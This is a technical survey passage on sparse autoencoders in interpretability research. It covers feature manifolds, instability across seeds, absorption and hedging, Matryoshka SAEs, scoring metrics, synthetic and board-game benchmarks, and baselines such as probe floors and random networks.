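When an SAE covers a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, with ever shorter segments, it uses up latents that could have represented other features. Suppose a curve is active on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would reduce the loss on each of them by 0.001. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.0001. If the latent instead represented a rare feature that occurs on one token in 100,000, and reduced the loss by 0.9 each time, the average would fall by only 0.000009, so training would use the latent for the curve.

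*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* turns this competition into a model. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curve covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If every feature is such a curve and β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

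With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling the dictionary yields about 66% more features. A single curve can limit how many features an SAE discovers. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million.

Whether this happens in real networks is unknown, because it depends on the shapes and frequencies of their features. In artificial data where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and did not cover the curve. If real features vary in strength in the same way, the problem may be minor.

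Even latents that cover the whole curve can divide it in the wrong places. Suppose a network stores temperature along a curve, and its next layer switches from "cold" to "mild" at 10 °C. An SAE whose latents each cover four degrees might have one for 8–12 °C, which fires on both sides of the switch. Training on activations alone gives the SAE no information about where the switch is. Shorter segments reduce the overlap but leave the analyst with more latents to combine. The network may also not divide the curve into segments at all, as when it adds days by rotating a circle.

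When a sparse autoencoder covers a curve with many latents, neighbouring latents have similar directions and are active on adjacent ranges of the curve. For example, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle are 15° apart, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its neighbours. Grouping the latents recovers the plane that contains the circle, but finding out how the network uses that plane requires interventions.

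### Different seeds and less data

Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds could learn substantially different features. An analyst might hope that true features would recur across runs and wrong latents would not. To see which latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept 64 active.

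A latent counted as present in another run if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own (an angle of at most about 46°). About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Extending training to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of latents unstable.

The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

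| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

In TopK SAEs, latents were more stable across seeds when L0 was lower, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low produces wrong latents. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a latent is correct. Absorption and hedging both lower the training loss, so training may produce the same wrong latent with every seed.

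The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared proportion was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

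Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, even though most individual latents were still different. Loosely matched latents can also respond to unrelated inputs. In one pair with middling similarity, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while the reference latent responded to mathematical expressions and code. More data didn't steadily reduce absorption, which fits the view that absorption comes from the training objective.

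### Whether a stable part is enough

One reply to these results is that the unstable latents don't matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing latents from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatically generated descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

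This supports using the stable latents to describe most of what a layer does. It is weaker evidence about a particular rare variable, because anything that occurs on few tokens has little effect on the average loss. An analyst interested in one latent should train several SAEs and check whether that latent reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the combined SAE. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, although the extra training made some of the latents less reproducible.

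A second reply is that the latents may change between runs while the subspace they span stays the same. If several features lie in one plane, different runs can describe that plane with different directions. A test of this idea used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those 20 reappeared at a rate of only about 25%, even though their subspaces were similar across runs.

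In GPT-2, the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs well, so the instability has some structure. But these latents occupied an effective 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so we can't use such a large subspace to find where the network stores temperature. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

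### Comparing whole sets of latents

The full set of active latents may be more dependable than any one of them. If latents corresponded to independent properties, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns by adding up to five adjectives to sentences such as "This is a shovel" and comparing the active latents at the noun.

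Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the loss grew as they added adjectives. In artificial data, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs had kept most of the expected latents. (A TopK SAE can't pass the test, since every new latent has to displace an old one.)

It is not clear why the latents are lost. In the middle layers of the main model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. At the noun, about 80% of those had fallen to around zero before the nonlinearity, and few had become strongly negative. This looks more like fading than active suppression. The network may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case the lost latents reflect a real change in the model. Either way, a small overlap between two sets of latents doesn't show that the inputs have little in common.

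### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are a proposed remedy for absorption. They arrange their latents in a fixed order and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. In simplified form, the loss is

Σₘ (‖h − ĥₘ‖² + λ·Sₘ)

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. TopK versions leave out the penalty.

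Suppose the latent for f₁ is in the first group and the latent for f₂ comes later. If the f₁ latent doesn't activate on "short", the first group can't reconstruct the 0.75 along f₁, which adds 0.75², or 0.56, to its squared error on that word. Absorption therefore now carries a reconstruction penalty. The nested loss also favors putting common, general features first.

But the first group is a narrow SAE, so it hedges. It has room for only one of the two latents, and its reconstruction loss alone would push that latent toward the mixed direction (0.87, 0.50). Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude in their work on hedging that Matryoshka SAEs solve absorption but increase hedging. Weighting the groups differently in the loss gave a better balance, but both problems remained.

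This is a concern at the group sizes used in practice. Ghosh and colleagues used nested groups of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 latents for one Matryoshka SAE. The first three groups have fewer than 4,096 latents, the range in which ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B showed the most hedging.

Matryoshka SAEs don't make the set of active latents more predictable either. Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same losses in Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma models as in other types, and took this as a sign that absorption alone doesn't explain the missing latents. A Matryoshka SAE is still a reasonable choice when an analyst needs a latent that fires on every instance of a general feature, such as every hot day. The analyst should then check whether that latent also responds to humidity on days that aren't hot, because hedging is the more likely error in this design.

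## Scoring an extracted feature against a known variable

Measuring absorption or hedging directly requires comparing a latent with the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. Researchers therefore test SAEs in settings where they built the features themselves or can compute the variables exactly.

### Where the truth is known

The simplest setting has no network. The experimenter chooses a direction for each feature, decides at random which features are on in each sample, and adds up the directions of those features, each scaled by the feature's strength. These synthetic activations can show that a tool fails even when its assumptions hold. They can't show that real networks have features of this kind. They also can't test whether a network uses a feature, because no later layer takes the vectors as input.

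Extracted features can also be scored in networks trained on board games. The position can be computed from the list of moves, which gives exact labels for hundreds of variables, such as "there is a knight on F3". But these variables generate the data, and the network's own features may differ from them. Othello-GPT, for example, represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. The true feature directions are also unknown, so extracted directions can only be compared with those of trained probes.

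An experimenter can also start from a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The experimenter then knows what each part computes, although ordinary training might never produce such weights. The transformers in *InterpBench* (2024) are closer to ordinary networks. Of these, 85 were trained to follow the same steps as Tracr programs, and one was trained on a simplified language task. They have up to four attention heads (components that move information between positions), while Tracr's usually have one or two, so some heads play no part in the program.

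The known variables in InterpBench are whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, not directions. The benchmark therefore suits methods that locate a computation, but it isn't directly applicable to SAEs, as *SynthSAEBench* notes (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

### Scoring directions

Let gᵢ be the direction of true feature i and dⱼ the decoder direction of latent j, all of length one. The simplest score finds the most similar latent for each true feature:

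best(i) = maxⱼ (gᵢ · dⱼ)

This cosine similarity is 1 when a latent points exactly along the feature. The value expected by chance depends on the number of directions and dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35, so an average of 0.35 would be no better than chance.

One latent can be the best match for several features. If temperature and humidity are perpendicular, a single latent halfway between them gives both a score of 0.71. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) prevents this by pairing features and latents one to one:

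MCC = (1/n) · Σ |gᵢ · dⱼ|

The sum runs over the matched pairs, and n is the number of features or the number of latents, whichever is smaller. Despite its name, the score used here averages cosines, not correlations. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the largest total. Simply taking the best pair first can go wrong, as these cosines show:

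| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Humidity | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing temperature with latent 1 leaves humidity with latent 2, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs temperature with latent 2 and humidity with latent 1, for an average of 0.8.

*Uniqueness* is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Two latents that both point along temperature have a uniqueness of 0.5. A high value is weak evidence by itself, because random directions also tend to have different best matches. With 4,096 random latents and 16,384 features, uniqueness would be about 0.88.

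### Scoring firings

A latent can also act as a detector for a variable that is either present or absent. Precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it catches, measure how good a detector it is. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. These scores require labels but not the true directions, so an analyst can use them on a real network. The analyst must decide what counts as firing. SynthSAEBench counts any strength above zero as firing, while other studies try several thresholds.

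F1 depends on how common the variable is in the test set. If a latent fires on 90% of reports of hot days and 5% of other reports, and half the reports describe hot days, its precision is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.92. If only 1% describe hot days, false alarms outnumber correct firings, so the same latent's precision falls to 0.15 and its F1 to 0.26. An F1 score therefore means little unless the analyst also states how often the variable occurs.

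### Both scores on the absorbed pair

In the earlier example of absorption, the general latent for "starts with S" had the direction (1, 0), and the specific latent for the word "short" had the direction (0.6, 0.8). The true directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with its feature | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 1.00 |
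| F1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The general latent has exactly the right direction but misses 30% of the words beginning with S, so an analyst who checked only directions would wrongly trust it to detect them all. The specific latent fires on exactly the right words, but its direction is 37° off. An analyst who checked only firings might switch it off to remove "short", without realising that this also removes "starts with S". The overall scores look good despite both problems, with an MCC of 0.90, a mean F1 of 0.91 and a uniqueness of 1. An analyst making a claim about one latent should report both its direction score and its firing score.

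The two kinds of score can disagree. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of firing can vary independently, even in SAEs that reconstruct every vector exactly. For example, two latents could both point along temperature, giving them a cosine of 1, but never fire together because one fires only on weekdays and the other only at weekends.

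*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that shows the same thing. It shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among the latents, which pairs each latent's firings with the wrong direction. The MCC can't change because the set of directions stays the same, so only a firing score can detect the mismatch. Another control uses the true directions and strengths, and scores 1 on both measures by construction.

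### Older disentanglement scores

Locatello and colleagues, and others who studied disentanglement in image models, used other scores. To compute one of these, DCI, researchers train a predictor for each true variable and examine which units it relies on. DCI has three parts: disentanglement, which is lower when a unit matters for several variables; completeness, which is lower when a variable needs several units; and informativeness, which measures how well the units predict the variables.

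The mutual information gap measures how much more the best unit reduces uncertainty about a variable than the second-best unit does, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about that variable. The score is zero when two units share a variable equally, but it may not penalize a unit that merges two variables.

If we treat the latents in the absorbed pair as on or off, the gap for "starts with S" is 0.37. Even the correct SAE, with a separate latent for each feature, scores only 0.77, because knowing that the word is "short" also reveals its first letter. The gap therefore penalises a correct SAE whenever the true variables are related, as they often are in language.

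### SynthSAEBench

Most tests on synthetic data have used only a few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be on only if its more general parent is, and only one child of each parent can be on at a time. Other features tend to occur together. The most common feature is on in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are on at once.

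They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives these results for an L0 of 25, which is about the average number of active features among the 4,096 most common:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 78% |
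| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 80% |
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of strengths | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 84% |

The SAEs' best F1 was 0.88, well below the 0.974 of linear probes trained with labels on the same activations. The activations therefore contained the information in linear form, but the SAEs did not fully separate it. As in SAEs for language models, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

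Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. They pick the latent most aligned with the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains, instead of choosing all the latents at once. When feature directions overlap, this can select the wrong latent. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are both on at strength 1, so the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). A third feature, with direction (0.894, 0.447), is off. The vector's dot product is 1.6 with each active feature's direction but 1.79 with the third, so matching pursuit picks the third feature first. That feature alone reconstructs the vector almost perfectly, so the two active features are missed.

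To test whether overlap was responsible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but had lower MCC and F1. The other designs explained less variance. Anyone choosing an SAE by explained variance would have picked the one that was worst at detecting features.

Direction scores (MCC) also rose in two tests while firing scores (F1) fell. Raising L0 from 20 to 25 lowered the F1 of BatchTopK SAEs from 0.82 to 0.73, while their MCC rose slightly. In another test, making each feature's strength more variable raised the MCC and lowered the F1 of every design. Strong firings made the directions easier to learn, but weak ones were hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

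### A more crowded test

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0, then measured each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any of the SAE's latents.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its fixed limit on active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

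They then made some features far more common than others, as in real networks, with frequencies ranging from about 6% to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, largely the most common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

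### Why the two tests give different pictures

An SAE's latents can be good detectors even if the SAE misses most features, so an F1 of 0.88 is compatible with a recovery rate of 7–9%. SynthSAEBench averages F1 over latents, so missing features don't lower the score. Its best SAE has 4,096 latents, which can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 features one to one. Korznikov and colleagues count every true feature, so each missing one lowers the recovery rate.

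The features also overlap more in the 100-dimensional test. With 20 active features of similar strength in random directions, the interference in a dot product is typically 45% of one feature's strength (√(20/100) = 0.45). In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, it is about 21%. Rare features are also harder to learn, and the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is over 100 times as common as the rarest in the 100-dimensional test.

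TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common, so crowding isn't a complete explanation. SynthSAEBench did not test an ordinary TopK SAE, so it is unclear whether that advantage would hold with correlated and hierarchical features.

Both tests assume that features are linear, so they leave out circular ones such as the days of the week. Their designers also had to guess how many features a real network has and how those features are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a language model. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, although Matryoshka SAEs also do well on tests with real language models despite poor reconstruction. Neither test can show that a particular latent in a real model represents temperature.

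### Scores from board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored SAEs on trained networks instead. They used Othello-GPT and a network of the same design trained on 16 million chess games. Each variable was the presence of one type of piece on one square, which gave 768 variables for chess and 128 for Othello. They used only the activations just before white's move, to avoid confusion between "mine" and "white".

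*Coverage* takes the F1 of the best latent for each variable and averages over the variables. *Reconstruction* allows several latents to share a variable:

1. On 1,000 training games, list every latent that detects the variable with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On new games, predict that the variable is present if any latent on its list fires.
3. Compute the F1 of the predicted board in each position, and average over positions.

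The best results were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage if many latents each detect a variable only in particular configurations. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on F3, and on no other positions. Each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, but together they detect the knight perfectly. A reconstruction score of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that any one latent means "there is a knight on F3".

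SAEs with 8,192 latents beat those with 4,096 on coverage and reconstruction, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and how well the network predicted moves from the rebuilt activations. But coverage and reconstruction depend on the researchers' list of variables. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that fires when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, which doesn't count if the list contains only pieces and squares. They scored a separate list of strategic properties for chess.

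*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later reused these scores and found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the chess network, and somewhat worse results when L0 was 150 or higher. That is a large number of active latents for activation vectors with 512 entries. The advantage Matryoshka SAEs had in SynthSAEBench therefore didn't carry over to this network.

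Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added a variable that describes whether a move breaks the rules, rather than describing a position. They measured the distance between Othello-GPT's activation vectors at consecutive moves, and compared these distances before and after a possible violation. The resulting score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. When they measured distances between latent strengths instead, the best of eight SAE designs reached about 75%. This method uses all the latents at once, so the result shows that they carry information about the rules but doesn't match any individual latent to a rule.

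### Dividing one feature among several latents

Reconstruction measures how well a group of latents covers a variable, but not how much each one contributes. *Optimal transport*, a method for moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, can measure the shares. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare two SAEs trained on the same layer. Each latent's weight is its average squared strength, divided by the total for its SAE. If f and f′ are the strengths of two latents from different SAEs, the cost of moving a unit of weight between them is

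cost = 2 · (1 − ρ), where ρ = mean(f·f′) / √(mean(f²) · mean(f′²))

The cost is zero when the two latents' firing strengths are always proportional, and 2 when the latents never fire together. The lowest-cost plan moves all the weight from one SAE to the other, and may divide one latent's weight among several latents in the other SAE. In practice, the method also adds a penalty that spreads the weight more evenly.

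One SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", with weights 0.65 and 0.35. In a second SAE, which has absorption, the general "starts with S" latent has weight 0.46 and the latent for "short" has weight 0.54. Without the extra penalty, the optimal plan for moving weight from the first SAE to the second sends 70% of the "starts with S" latent's weight to the general latent and 30% to the latent for "short". That 30% is exactly the share of cases the general latent loses to absorption, which a one-to-one matching can't represent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this result for idealised absorption, but in a full dictionary many other latents could also receive that weight.

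The shares also depend on which latent you start from. In two SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories, a pair of latents had top words that included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other latent's weight. The first latent is mostly contained in the second, which also covers other cases, so calling them the same feature would hide a difference between them.

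This method compares one SAE with another, so it can't show that either is correct. To score an SAE against the truth, an analyst would have to replace the other SAE with the true strengths, which is possible with synthetic data. The shares also change with the texts used and the strength of the extra penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that a large share doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the output.

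### Requiring several latents at once

Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction rule predicts a variable if any latent on a list fires. For some variables, requiring every latent in a group to fire works better. If temperature lies along one direction, a single ReLU latent can't fire only on mild days, but one latent could fire on mild and hot days, and another on mild and cold days. If the three kinds of day are equally common, each latent detects mild days with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two latents fire together only on mild days, so requiring both to fire gives an F1 of 1.

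Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested combinations of latents by ranking the latents by F1 and requiring the top few to fire together. On an artificial concept surrounded by others, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.41 with one latent to 0.89 with seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.45 to 0.77 with five latents. For sentences from one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.59 with three.

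With ReLU SAEs, combining several latents gave the highest score for 13 of 15 concepts from images and reviews. When TopK SAEs were also included, the best result for 12 of the 15 came from a single TopK latent, whose region can have several boundaries. A low F1 for one latent is therefore not enough to conclude that an SAE has failed to represent a variable.

### From concepts to latents and back

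Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a whole system of human concepts survives translation into latents. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. The test has two steps:

1. Find all the latents that fire on every input in the set.
2. Find all the inputs on which every one of those latents fires.

If the latents that fire on every example of a concept fire together on no other inputs, they represent the concept exactly. Suppose the concept is "hot", defined as days above 25 °C, and the only latent that fires on all of those days fires on exactly the days above 20 °C. Going from the hot days to that latent and back to the days it fires on then gives all days above 20 °C, so the latent represents "warm" rather than "hot".

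For a language model, they loosened the requirement and matched each concept to the most selective latent that fired on 70% of its examples. They tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens, using concepts such as "starts with S" and "starts with ST". Matching each latent back to a concept recovered the original for only 0.3% of the concepts. A letter's latent approximately matched that letter in 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented "b near the start".

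The latents also rarely matched the relations between concepts. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the set of inputs for the "st" latent should lie strictly inside the set for the "s" latent. This held for only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs. In 39% of them, both concepts mapped to the same latent, as "wa" and "w" did. In 29%, neither latent's set contained the other's.

These results also complicate the account of absorption as a specific feature taking cases from a general one. In one SAE, the "s" latent missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them instead. That latent also fired on "estanding", so it did not represent "starts with ST". In almost every case, neither the absorbing latent's set nor the general latent's set contained the other.

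The low scores apply to concepts based on spelling, matched to one latent at a time, so they don't imply that the latents lack any sensible organisation. Zhang and colleagues started from the latents instead and looked for a broader latent that fired on most of each one's tokens. They found, for example, that latents for Reuters and CNN each paired with a broader one for news media. About 70% of the pairs whose broader latent fired on fewer than 1% of tokens consisted of a category and one of its members.

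## Baselines that a claimed match must beat

To judge a score, an analyst needs to know what it would have been if the claimed match were false. Suppose a temperature probe explains 70% of the variance in thermometer readings. If every report also gives the date, and the date alone explains 65%, the probe's score reveals very little about the network. The same score would be far more impressive if all the reports came from a single week. Analysts should first check how well the input alone predicts the variable, because this doesn't require access to the network and can make the later comparisons unnecessary.

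### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, such as the date. For a variable T and a description O, it is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

which is the fraction of T's variance that O accounts for. The *ceiling* is the same quantity with the whole input in place of O. The activations are a function of the input, so no probe can beat the ceiling. The gap between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and the probe's share of it is

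(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.65, a ceiling of 0.90 and a probe score of 0.70, the share is (0.70 − 0.65)/(0.90 − 0.65), or 20%. A negative share means the probe scored lower than a predictor that doesn't use the network.

An analyst estimates the floor by fitting several linear and nonlinear predictors to the description and testing them on new data. The analyst should choose the description before looking at the probe's score. If there is no obvious choice, trying a series of increasingly detailed descriptions shows how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

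Garg used three such descriptions for Othello-GPT, none of which accounts for flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The last three columns give each probe's share of the headroom.

| The floor predictor knows | Floor for colour | Linear colour probe | Flexible colour probe | Linear "mine/theirs" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
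| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

As we saw earlier, the last predictor beats the linear colour probe, so that probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The "mine/theirs" probe closes 92% of the gap between a similar baseline of 0.81 and a perfect score, which it could not do without information about flips. A predictor that predicted some of the flips would raise the baseline again.

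Hewitt and Liang introduced an earlier form of this idea, the control task, in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained a probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's score on the real labels is therefore informative only if it is much higher than the score on the arbitrary ones. The control task measures how much a probe can learn on its own, unlike a floor, which measures how well the input alone predicts the labels.

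### Published probes above their floors

Garg also computed floors for probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained to predict the coordinates of named places from the activations of two Llama-2 models. Garg's floor predicted the coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of the two- to four-character fragments in each name. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variance and the probes explained 88–91%, so the probes recovered at least 70% of the headroom between the floor and a perfect score. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, compared with 22% for the probe on the smaller model and 36% for the probe on the larger. Names in the city often include a borough or a number, and we can't tell from the probe scores whether the probes rely on such clues or on a map of the city inside the network.

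Probes of a chat model's activations predicted the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the wording of the conversation reached 92–98%. Language models playing users with those attributes had generated the conversations, so the text contained many clues to them. The network may still represent its user, but testing for that would require conversations whose text contains fewer such clues.

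Nobody can compute the true ceiling for these language tasks, so Garg set it to 1. The shares are approximate because this ceiling makes a positive share too low, while a floor predictor that misses some of the clues makes it too high.

### When the data change

A probe's score can also fall because the data became less informative. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several studies of it. Each study had a known sampling error. The true effects also varied between studies by a hidden amount, which the network had to infer to weight the studies correctly. A probe for the logarithm of the studies' total precision had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data, but 0.40 on data where sampling error dominated.

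The probe's share of the headroom hardly changed, from 78% to 82%, although the representation seemed to have got worse. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisier studies contain less information about the hidden variation, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09.

The weather model could have the same problem if the date almost determines the temperature in a given place, which raises the floor, or if the reports contain few clues about heat or cold, which lowers the ceiling. In either case, a probe could score only slightly above the floor, even if the network represented temperature perfectly.

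### Untrained networks

A baseline computed from a description of the input depends on which description the analyst chooses. An untrained network with the same architecture as the trained one avoids that choice because it receives the whole input. Whatever a probe reads from the untrained network can't have been learned by that network.

Such probes can do surprisingly well. In one of the experiments with interacting agents, Ehrlich and colleagues could read both agents' belief states (the probabilities of their hidden states, given the past) with an R² of at least 0.83 before any training. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, and these inputs were simple, with eight tokens per sequence and only six possible tokens. Training still made a large difference. It raised R² to at least 0.998, reducing the unexplained variance from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%.

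The same experiments show why shuffled labels are too weak a control. Probes fitted to beliefs from other, randomly chosen sequences explained almost nothing at any stage of training. Probes fitted to the correct beliefs did better even in the untrained network, so beating shuffled labels shows only that the activations contain some information about the variable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random networks.

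An automatic test scored each latent. A language model wrote an explanation of the latent from passages in which it fired. The model then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent really fired on them. In the largest model tested, latents from trained and random networks scored about equally well, while the gap was wider in small models. When a token got a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell close to chance, so the test doesn't give everything a high score.

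One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure in the input. If an input vector is a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, multiplying it by any matrix M gives

M·(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …) = a₁(M·d₁) + a₂(M·d₂) + …

The features' directions change but their strengths stay the same, so a feature rarely active in the input is also rarely active in the output. An SAE may therefore recover the structure of the text from an untrained network. In small experiments, random layers with ReLU neurons even seemed to make the data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their result.

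The latents did differ. Those from random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while in later layers those from the trained network fired on more varied tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "rain" is easy to explain, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network learned. A latent for high temperature should fire on "scorching", "sweltering" and "35 °C" alike. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores can't show whether SAEs find anything new in trained networks.

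### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and compared a fully trained SAE with three versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
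|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder, but not the latents' directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and each direction by up to 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The directions and the firing thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

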